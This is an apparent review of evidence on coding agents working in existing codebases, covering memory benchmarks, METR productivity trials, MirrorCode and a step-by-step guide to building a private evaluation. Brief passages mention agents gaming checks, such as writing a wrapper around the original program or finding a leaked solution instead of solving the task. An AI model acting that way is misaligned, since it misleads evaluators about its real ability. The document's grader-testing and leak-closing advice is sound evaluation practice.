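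An agent that reuses its earlier work can also repeat its mistakes. Froger and colleagues describe a separate test with office-assistant tasks in which an agent wrote a script that stopped fetching contacts after 130. The agent reused the script in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts to fetch.

Another approach is to store selected lessons in a memory system and retrieve them when they seem relevant. In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had an agent do earlier tasks from a repository, build a memory from them, and then attempt a later task. On 133 tasks that the agent usually failed, success rose from 35.3% without memory to 42.6% with the best of five memory systems. On 50 tasks that it usually solved, memory made almost no difference on average, because it caused about as many failures as successes. The researchers found 115 failures in which memory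 had visibly misled the agent, most often into applying an old solution to the wrong part of the code. Giving the agent the full record of its earlier work, rather than summaries, cut the number of steps by about a third.

These gains may depend on which system stores the memories. *VibeMemBench* (2026) contains 111 tasks, each with an earlier experience that improved the result in a reference test when supplied directly. When four memory systems had to find and store such experience themselves, 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than using no memory.

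Models may also have little left to learn about familiar public projects. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with tasks built around local rules that the model can't know beforehand. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that stores the price of electronics in cents and other prices in dollars. Halfway through, the tables change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. A bespoke billing service could easily have both inconsistent units and changing tables.

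They measure learning by running the same system with and without its earlier experience:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in view did best, achieving 25.4% of the possible improvement on average across six subjects, only one of which is software engineering. Dedicated memory systems did worse than keeping the history. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback, which would be harmful on a system with many exceptions.

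*Learning to Commit* (2026) points out that an agent learning from its own unchecked attempts may only reinforce its errors. Its method has the agent attempt changes from the project's past, compares each attempt with what the developers did, and records the differences as guidance for later tasks. A company could do this with its own code history, although the comparison would show what the developers changed but often not why.

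Sequences of 40 tasks are also short compared with the year that human newcomers can need to learn a large system. These benchmarks don't show whether an agent would keep improving over that time, or whether its notes would fill up with outdated rules.

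## Measurements of developers at work on new and existing code

The benchmarks described so far leave nearly all the work to the agent. In a company, a programmer usually decides what to delegate, then checks and repairs the result. An agent that fails half the time can still save work if its failures are easy to spot. But if checking the changes takes longer than writing them by hand, even an agent that usually succeeds can waste time. Studies of developers at work measure the combined effect of the agent's work and the programmer's.

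### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers worked on projects that they knew well. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, and the projects were about ten years old with 1.1 million lines of code.

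Each developer listed real issues to work on, most of them no longer than about two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that issue. Developers who could use it were free to choose any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 issues, 136 of them with AI allowed. The trial measured

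change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

The issues took developers 19% longer when they could use AI. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction in time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The raw averages differed by 34%, but the issues with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts. The 19% figure adjusts for this. Developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, so they may sometimes have done more than the issue required. But those who said AI had expanded their tasks slowed down less than the others, so extra work probably doesn't explain the result.

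Developers can evidently misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points, even right after doing the work. METR (2026) has since surveyed people on the value of AI tools, but regards such surveys only as a flawed complement to other evidence, because people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

### A follow-up with missing tasks

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

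| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The results lean towards a speed-up, though both new intervals include zero. METR thinks they probably understate the benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

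The timings were less reliable too. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, and then found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are only very weak evidence of how much faster. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, arrives at a speed-up of about 20% by making deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, and doesn't present this as a best guess.

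The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller, less mature and more greenfield ones. Their estimated saving was smaller than that of the returning developers, though it should have been larger if AI helps most with new code. The intervals overlap too much to draw a conclusion from this difference, and the groups differed in other ways, but the follow-up does not support the idea that existing code held developers back.

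### What familiarity with a system is worth

A small experiment at METR shows how much faster people work on code they know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports how long the maintainers of a private METR repository took to resolve five recent issues, one of which METR split in two. METR also gave some of the issues to skilled outside contractors who had never seen the code. Maintainers graded the results as they would a pull request, from 0 (needs fundamental rework) to 1 (can be merged as is).

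| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error when drawing a plot | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min | 1 |
| Reweighting in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 6 | 93 min | 0.25 |
| Second half of the split issue | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min | 1 |
| Comments in ten Python files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min | 0.75 |

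METR summarises this as a slowdown of 5 to 18 times, but the figure comes from only four pairs of timings. One pair involved a slightly different version of the task, and another involved a contractor whose work still needed changes before merging.

The ratio also depends heavily on the length of the task. A commenter on *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* argues that it should shrink as tasks get longer, because a newcomer who needs months to learn a system doesn't need those months again for every month of work. METR's timings fit this. The ratios vary by a factor of three, but the extra time is fairly steady at between 64 and 93 minutes, as if the contractors needed about 80 minutes to learn the code whatever the task. One of METR's other issues took a maintainer 235 minutes. With the same 80 minutes added, a contractor would need about 315, or 1.3 times as long. The extra time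 would probably be higher, since a longer task tends to involve more of the system. So familiarity may matter most for small changes, which are also the ones teams make most often.

METR also ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on these issues. Their success rates were roughly what METR would expect given the contractors' times, and much lower than it would expect given the maintainers' times. In about 30 attempts, no model added the comments to the ten Python files, a task that took a maintainer under five minutes. Unlike the contractors, who had to ask what some of the project's tools were, the models knew the tools but lost track of the wider codebase.

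This affects how to read METR's time horizons, which are based mostly on contractors' times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who had worked on a billing service for years might do an equivalent job on it in half an hour. A manager who reads "two hours" as two hours of that person's time would expect far too much of the agent.

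### Field data on greenfield and existing code

The largest speed-ups come from experiments with new code. In one early study, developers using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type, wrote a small JavaScript web server 55.8% faster than a control group. Becker and colleagues point out that the server was very basic, that the developers could see the tests, and that the models had probably trained on many similar programs. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted work on an existing company system, contrasts this result with a trial covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The average gain in that trial was 26%, but it was concentrated among junior developers, and senior developers who knew their codebase had little or no measurable gain.

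The most widely quoted comparison of new and existing code is a Stanford study by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. They analysed millions of commits by more than 100,000 engineers and reported that AI raised productivity by up to 40% on simple tasks in new projects, but by only 0% to 10% on complex tasks in existing systems.

In *Will AI Replace Software Engineers*, the slides for a September 2025 talk, Denisov-Blanch (2025) rejects counts of commits and pull requests as measures of output, because tasks vary in size and some only fix bugs that AI introduced. Denisov-Blanch's group instead uses the judgement of a panel of experts as its standard. No panel could read millions of commits, so the group scores them with software trained to imitate the experts' ratings. The group then subtracts rework (changes that redo or repair recent code). According to a summary by the conference organiser AI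 Engineer, subtracting rework cuts the apparent gain in output from 30–40% to 15–20%.

The direction of the difference is plausible, and it agrees with the smaller experiments. Its size is much less certain, for several reasons:

- The headline comparison changes two things at once. Simple work on new code differs from complex work on old code in difficulty as well as age, so the gap between 40% and 10% overstates what existing code costs by itself.
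- Nobody assigned the tools or the projects at random. Teams that build new products may also have different developers, deadlines and habits.
- Automatic scores work less well where the value of a change depends on local knowledge. A charity exemption that reuses the company's rounding function is short and easily looks like less work than one that duplicates it.
- The figures for complex work on existing code are only indicative, and the talk labels its curve of shrinking gains in larger codebases as illustrative.

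They also describe tools that were in use by mid-2025, so they share the age problem of METR's first trial.

More recent data confirm at least that counting code is misleading. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of over 100,000 GitHub developers, finds that successive AI tools, up to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits by a cumulative 180%, while the number of projects rose by only 50%. A company that measured its agents by commits would have reported more than three times the gain it would have found by counting projects.

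### Rebuilding whole programs from a precise specification

Agents can now write programs from scratch that would take a person weeks to write. The clearest evidence comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026. The agent has to recreate an entire command-line program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the original that it can run on any input but not inspect. The 25 target programs include Unix utilities, interpreters and tools for cryptography and bioinformatics.

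Epoch AI counts the task as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees. The tests run on a separate machine that doesn't contain the original, so a wrapper around it, such as Codex wrote in the trial of *RepoMod-Bench*, wouldn't work.

Epoch AI's main example of success is gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees that has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a programmer without AI would need between two and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. They failed only on an unusual case in a little-used command for editing dates, but under the benchmark's rule the task still doesn't count as solved. Opus 4.7 led at launch with 56%, according to The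 Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, and every model failed the most complex tasks.

The programs are public, so the models may have seen the originals in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt some programs that the models showed no sign of remembering, and failed on others that the models seemed to remember. Memory therefore probably doesn't explain most of the successes, though it could still have helped.

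As in a translation, an agent rebuilding gotree in MirrorCode can run the original program whenever it isn't sure what a command should do, and can organise the new code as it likes. Little maintenance work comes with such a complete specification. For example, when finance asks the billing team to exempt charities, no existing program produces the right invoices. MirrorCode's tasks also never require the agent to extend its program later, so duplicate functions don't make any later work harder.

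Precise requirements and output that the agent can check for itself may matter more than whether the code is new. SlopCodeBench starts from an empty folder, yet agents did badly on it because the requirements arrived in stages and the agents had to keep modifying their own programs.

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make an existing model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Although the code already existed, the goal was a single number that anyone could measure by running the script. Everyone in the pilot used AI, so it doesn't show how either group compares with people working without AI.

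### Why AI slowed expert maintainers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown in the 2025 trial and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, developers' familiarity with their projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable AI output, and knowledge that the AI lacked. They warn that the trial was too small to establish any of these individually.

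Familiarity works partly by making the developer a tougher competitor. Suppose a task takes a developer *d* minutes alone, that asking an agent and checking its work takes *r* minutes, and that the result is usable with probability *p*. If the developer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, then

expected time with the agent = *r* + (1 − *p*)*d*

The agent saves time only if its success rate, *p*, is greater than *r*/*d*, the time needed to review its change divided by the time needed to do the job by hand. METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade an agent's change to their repository, and contractors took 8. On a job that takes a maintainer 5 minutes, the agent would have to succeed more than 70% of the time to save time. For a contractor who needs 81 minutes for the same job, a 10% success rate would be enough. This calculation leaves out the time spent writing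 the request, and assumes that the reviewer notices every failure and that failed attempts are worthless. Even so, it shows how an agent with the same success rate for both can slow down a maintainer and speed up a newcomer. A slowdown among experts is therefore not direct evidence that an agent's benchmark score was wrong.

The trial's data are consistent with this. Developers slowed down more on the kinds of issues they had often handled before, and less on issues where they needed to look things up. One developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in version control) thought AI had saved three hours.

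Missing context also limited what the AI could do. Developers compared it to a new contributor who edits the wrong place. One explained that a particular line was needed for an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no way to detect and which was very hard to convey in a prompt. But Cursor once found a test helper function that the developer hadn't known existed.

High quality standards probably explain much of the gap between the trial and benchmark scores. In METR's review of 18 issues from two of the trial's projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests roughly as often as its time horizon on METR's usual tasks would suggest. METR therefore concludes that the core programming was no harder than in its benchmarks. But none of the patches METR reviewed was ready to merge, and METR estimated that fixing one would take 42 minutes on average. Developers on these projects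 also discuss their changes in public and document them well, so private conversations that the agent couldn't see are unlikely to explain the gap.

In the trial, developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and three-quarters said they read every line of AI-written code. Yet screen recordings show that they spent only about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up that code, and 4% waiting for it. A 19% slowdown means that about 16% of the time spent on AI-allowed issues was extra, so neither activity alone explains the slowdown.

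Inexperience with the tools is a weaker explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but these developers slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody became clearly faster over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Much longer practice might still have helped.

The age of the models is harder to dismiss. They were among the best available at the time, but within a year the estimate for returning developers moved from a slowdown to a speed-up. Better models can't be given all the credit for that change, because those developers had also had a year to learn to use agents, and they withheld some of their most promising tasks. Still, the change makes the 19% slowdown a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

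### What newer agents have changed

Agents now do much more by themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 87% of the tasks that Databricks took from its own code. In METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe abilities relevant to AI research as improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. It is less clear that each improvement in benchmark scores leads to more finished work.

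On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used this suspension to estimate the effect of having Fable 5. The study compared the public pull requests of 297 Fable 5 users before, during and after the suspension with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The estimate assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

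The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades in 2026, after which developers' merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2).

However, the merge rate is a crude measure. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged, so the rate could not have risen much. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. The result can't show whether Fable 5's changes were better or whether a strict maintainer would have accepted more of them.

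The number of merged pull requests had more room to grow. Developers who upgraded got 2.4% more merged per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. A large jump in output is therefore unlikely, although the count doesn't capture time saved on the same work. Hua's preferred explanation is that developers mostly delegate tasks that the older model could already do. If so, a higher score on difficult benchmark tasks makes little difference until developers delegate harder work. Hua found no sign that they did so in the first week after an upgrade.

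Reviewers may also be unable to keep up. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 companies that adopted AI tools at different times. Agents raised coding productivity, but output rose by less because reviews took longer, attracted more comments and more often led to revisions. Review could limit output more on a bespoke system than elsewhere. If only two people know the billing service well enough to notice a broken accounts export, an agent that writes twice as many changes doubles the number those two have to read.

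The best scores also do not yet guarantee work that an employer would accept as it stands. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its index of general capability. Because the tasks come from a research organisation rather than a software company, the results are better evidence of a general gap between scores and usable work than of how models perform at maintenance.

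## How to build an evaluation for a particular system

Epoch AI could tell that all six models fell short because it gave them its own work and knew what it would accept from an employee. A company can test coding agents on its own code in the same way. Suppose its billing team wants to choose between two agents and find out how much work it could give the better one. The team has merged 400 changes in the past six months and plans to turn 60 of them into tasks.

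### Choosing the changes

The team first sorts the 400 changes into bug fixes, improvements, restructuring, and adaptations to outside changes such as new tax rules. If 30% are bug fixes, 18 of the 60 tasks should be too. Within each type, the team should pick at random, because people choosing by hand tend to favour tidy or memorable changes.

Some changes won't work as tasks, for example because nobody can rebuild the old environment. The team should record which changes it drops and why. If it drops 25 of the first 85 because they span several services, the score will leave out almost 30% of the team's work. A few tasks should also come from abandoned requests, which don't appear in records of merged changes.

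Drawing a few extra tasks helps. According to AI Engineer, Badertdinov's team samples 10% more tasks than it needs, because some faults appear only when agents attempt them. The billing team would therefore start with 66.

### Hiding the solution

Each task starts from the code as it was before the change, but the agent may still be able to find the solution somewhere else. The finished charity exemption could be in any of these places:

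- later commits and other branches in the repository
- the ticket, the review discussion and the team's chat
- the company's code search, if it indexes the latest version
- the internal package server, if another program uses a newer release of the billing code
- documentation and instruction files that somebody updated afterwards.

The request can also lead the agent to the answer if it includes the number of the finished change, as Jha and colleagues found at Meta.

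It would be better to point the agent's code search at a frozen copy of the old code than to remove every internal tool. Removing them all would be safe, but the agent would then be tested without the code search that the team's programmers use. The team can check its work by telling an agent to look for an existing solution instead of writing one. If the agent finds one, the team closes that route and tries again.

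### Deciding what to grade

For each behaviour it plans to grade, the team writes down where the agent could learn of it. The charity task might have this list:

| Behaviour | Where the agent can learn it | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Charities pay no tax on invoices | The request | Hidden test |
| Refunds to charities include no tax | The refund code, which computes tax separately | Hidden test |
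| The accounts export still gets a tax line | The export's code, which the agent can read | Comparison with saved exports |
| Totals use the company's rounding function | Every other total in the service | Convention check |
| The exemption starts with the next invoice | A simulated colleague, if the agent asks | Hidden test |

If the second column is empty, the team has to add the information or stop grading that behaviour.

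*When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to compile evaluation criteria. Its benchmark has 43 tasks from large existing business systems. One automated pass extracts requirements from the written request without seeing the solution. Another lists what the accepted change did without guessing why. Comparing the two lists keeps incidental edits from becoming requirements. Business experts then review the resulting 750 criteria.

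Grading only what the request states outright would remove much of the difficulty. Eight models averaged 75.0 points out of 100 on tasks where they had to infer fewer than a quarter of the criteria, and 56.8 on tasks where they had to infer more than half. The size of the code change had little to do with the score.

### Grading in layers

The cheapest checks come first:

1. Hidden tests check the behaviour that the task requires.
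2. Regression tests check that everything else still works. They include the project's own tests and the saved results of a few thousand past invoices.
3. A scope check lists every file that the agent changed and the human programmer didn't. A reviewer decides whether the extra edits belong, since an agent that also repairs the refund code may have done better than the original programmer.
4. Convention checks cover the rules that matter most. The team first tries each check on invented cases, as SWE-CC's makers did.
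5. Two programmers who know the service review a sample of the patches without knowing who or what wrote them.

The team should report each layer separately, because a single combined score would hide differences between them. If an agent passes the hidden tests on 80% of tasks but reviewers would merge only half of its patches, the team knows it must set aside a lot of time for reviewing.

The graders need testing before any agent runs. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on the accepted human changes, which averaged 98.35 points, and experts confirmed that the missing points reflected real omissions. An empty patch, unrelated edits and patches from other tasks scored zero. A fake patch with the expected names but empty function bodies got partial credit on three criteria and full credit on none. The billing team could make the same kind of fake by adding an empty function called `is_charity_exempt`.

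Reviewers should judge human changes alongside the agents' changes, so that the team can divide the agents' acceptance rate by the human rate, as METR did. But reviewers may recognise code that their own team merged. New human solutions to the same tasks would avoid this problem, and the team can collect them when it compares the agents with its own staff.

### Documentation, experience and human comparisons

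Each agent should attempt the same tasks under three conditions:

- It has the code but no design documents or instruction files.
- It has the code and all the documentation that a new programmer would get.
- It has the documentation and has already done ten other tasks on the service, keeping its own notes.

In the third condition, the team restores the developers' code before each graded task, as Froger and colleagues did, so that only experience carries over. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark of changes to web applications, keeps the code and the conversation through ten requests. This is closer to ordinary use, but it mixes the benefit of experience with the damage done by earlier mistakes.

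If documentation raises the score a lot, the agent was probably missing facts the team had already written down. If only the earlier tasks help, the documents probably leave out something the agent can learn by working on the code. If neither helps, the agent may be failing because it programs poorly or doesn't follow rules it knows.

For the human comparison, the team picks 12 of the 60 tasks at random. One long-serving member and one programmer from another team do each task, and nobody gets a change that they wrote or reviewed. At two hours per attempt, this takes 48 person-hours. If the newcomers may ask colleagues questions, the agents need someone to ask too.

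Twelve tasks are too few for a precise average, but the results on individual tasks can still be informative. When a long-serving programmer fails a task, the team should suspect the test first. When the long-serving programmer passes and the newcomer fails, the task probably depends on local knowledge. When both people pass and the agent fails, unfamiliarity with the system alone doesn't explain the agent's failure.

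### How many tasks and runs

A score depends partly on which tasks the team happened to draw, and partly on luck, since an agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of uncertainty. With *T* tasks and *k* runs of each,

variance of the mean score = *b*²/*T* + *w*/(*Tk*)

Here *b* is the standard deviation of the agent's success rate from task to task, and *w* is the average variance between runs of the same task. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the result.

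Suppose *b* is 0.35 and *w* is 0.116. For ten tasks with eight runs each, as in Real-SWE, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.1225/10 + 0.116/80) = 0.23, or 23 percentage points

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80 | 23 points |
| 80 | 1 | 80 | 11 points |
| 60 | 3 | 180 | 10 points |
| 132 | 3 | 396 | 7 points |

Even unlimited runs of the same ten tasks would leave a margin of error of 22 points. Running eighty different tasks once each takes the same number of runs as running ten tasks eight times each, but halves the margin of error. However, the eighty tasks take much longer to prepare.

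The value of *w* is realistic for some agents. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each configuration on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 percentage points, which implies a *w* of 500 × 0.015², or about 0.11. But *w* ranged from about 0.02 to 0.16 across configurations, so the billing team should estimate its own value from a pilot, as Jarmak recommends.

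The pilot also shows which tasks are worth running repeatedly. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one agent gave the same result on 16 of 32 test points and mixed results on the other 16. The team can give extra runs to the tasks with mixed results, as long as it averages each task's results before combining them so that every task counts equally.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent. If 20 of the 60 involve the same tax module, an agent that misunderstands the module may fail all 20. Miller recommends correcting for related questions. On one reading test, the correction more than tripled the standard error.

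### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A choice between two agents needs fewer tasks if both attempt the same ones. If the refund task is unusually hard, it lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Assuming that *b* and *w* are the same for both agents, and that their success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of *r*,

variance of the difference = 2*b*²(1 − *r*)/*T* + 2*w*/(*Tk*)

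With 60 tasks, three runs and a correlation of 0.8, the margin for the difference is 9 points. If each agent had its own random set of 60 tasks, the correlation would be 0 and the margin would be 14 points. Each agent would then need about 150 tasks to bring the margin back to 9 points.

A high correlation is plausible, because *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found across many pairs of models that those with similar overall scores tend to do well and badly on the same questions. Most of the remaining noise usually came from differences between runs, so repeated runs help more when comparing agents than when estimating how well one agent performs.

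Even so, the evaluation can't reliably detect small differences. By Miller's formula, 60 tasks with three runs each would give the team an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 13 points. For the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference, it would need about 1,100 tasks. A team that expects its two candidates to be that close should probably choose on price.

### Planting a convention

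An agent's change may match a local convention because the agent read the code or because it always writes that way. To find out which, the team can make two copies of the billing service that differ in one rule:

1. Choose a rule with two versions that work equally well. In copy A, every tax function takes a customer's number and looks up the record. In copy B, it takes a record that has already been loaded. A tool such as RepoNorm, from He and colleagues, can help to find rules the code really follows.
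2. Rewrite the existing functions to make the second copy, and check that both copies pass all the tests.
3. Ask for the charity exemption in each copy, in the same words. The hidden tests look only at invoices, refunds and exports, so they accept either version.
4. Check which version the agent's new function uses.

The effect of the code on the agent's choice is then

effect = share of runs using B's version in copy B − share using B's version in copy A

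An agent that relies only on habit scores 0, and one that always follows the surrounding code scores 1. The tasks and tests are the same in both copies, so the difficulty of the request can't explain the result.

In a similar evaluation, *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on adding a feature to a small web program that manages tasks and projects. It studied six choices, including whether to return a task's ID as a number or as text. The agents used a number in all 60 runs with no examples in the code, and text in all 60 runs where every existing file used text. Across the six choices, agents followed their habits in 359 of 360 runs without examples, and followed the code in 359 of 360 runs where it consistently did the opposite of those habits.

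Whether agents adopted a pattern depended more on where the examples were than on how many there were. Agents extending the code for tasks adopted a pattern in 96% of runs when the three existing task files used it, but in only 4% when just the three project files did. On the billing service, an agent working on invoices might similarly ignore a rule that appears only in the refund code. The team could put a rule in different places to see how far the agent looks beyond the code it is changing.

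These results come from a program with only six relevant files, so the examples were hard to miss, and the instructions told the agents to follow existing conventions. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the test in four open-source projects without that instruction, the agents followed the nearby code for error handling in all 945 usable runs, but for response format in only 85% of 417 runs. Planting rules in a large private system is still a proposal, and agents may do worse there because the examples are harder to find.

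Older experiments changed far more than one rule. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* renamed pandas to "Monkey", and the success rate of OpenAI's Codex model fell from 18.9% to 1.5%. The drop shows how much the model relied on familiar names, but not whether it would notice a local convention.

Following existing code is sometimes the wrong choice, for example while the team is replacing its old tax function. The team can then add a third condition with a written rule that the new function takes priority. When Zhu and colleagues tested two of the six choices, such a rule worked in 59 of 60 runs even though all the existing code contradicted it, while a code example without the rule worked in 38.

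### Whether a private evaluation is worth building

Any team with a backlog of merged changes has the raw material for a benchmark that no model has trained on. Gaba and colleagues argue that the backlog already is such a benchmark, but someone still has to turn the changes into sound tasks. If two agents attempt 60 tasks three times under each of three conditions, they make 1,080 runs. At the $1.28 to $2.09 per task that Databricks paid, the runs would cost about $1,400 to $2,300. The staff time to prepare the tasks would cost far more. If each task takes a day to prepare, the team spends 60 working days before the first run, and FrontierCode's maintainers needed more than a working week per task.

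That expense makes sense for a company with hundreds of programmers, but probably not for a team of five. A small team could prepare 20 tasks, run each agent once on each, and read what it did. The margin of error would be about 21 points, too wide to rank similar agents, but the team would still see how each one fails. A team can also save money by running fewer tasks in routine comparisons. *DeltaSelect* (2026) does this with a subset of DeepSWE, though it warns that a subset can track the full score without covering every ability.

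Tasks also go out of date as the system and the models change. The team could replace a third of them every quarter with tasks based on recent changes. It can check whether the new tasks are harder by running the same unchanged agent on them and on the tasks they replace.

New tasks also protect against tuning an agent to the test. Liu and colleagues used failures on their 43 tasks to improve a harness, and its average score on the same tasks rose from 59.4 to 63.0 without a change of model. Some of that gain may not carry over to other work. The billing team can use old tasks to improve its prompts and tools, and hold back the newest ones until it has to make a decision.

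Nobody outside the company can check results on private code. This is a serious problem when a vendor uses the results to advertise a product, but a much smaller one for the billing team, which can inspect every task itself. If the team publishes its results, it can also report its selection rules, the number of changes it dropped, the results of its grader tests and the margins of error.

The results may also be of little use to anyone else, so companies can share methods much more safely than scores. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long public projects took to merge or close pull requests from agents. About two-fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after accounting for the agent, the change and the main features of the project. Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents' pull requests than in how they handled people's.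 Waiting time doesn't measure quality and depends heavily on reviewers' habits, but these differences are a reason not to assume that an agent's results on the billing service will hold for the company's warehouse software, let alone for another firm.

Poor transfer is also the main reason to build a private evaluation, since other people's results can't replace one. But the team's 60 tasks also only approximate its real work, so after adopting an agent, the team should record how often the agent's changes get merged without major rework and compare that with the rate the evaluation predicted. If reviewers would have merged 60% of the agent's patches in the evaluation but merge only 40% in daily use, the team should plan around the 40% and look for kinds of request missing from the evaluation.
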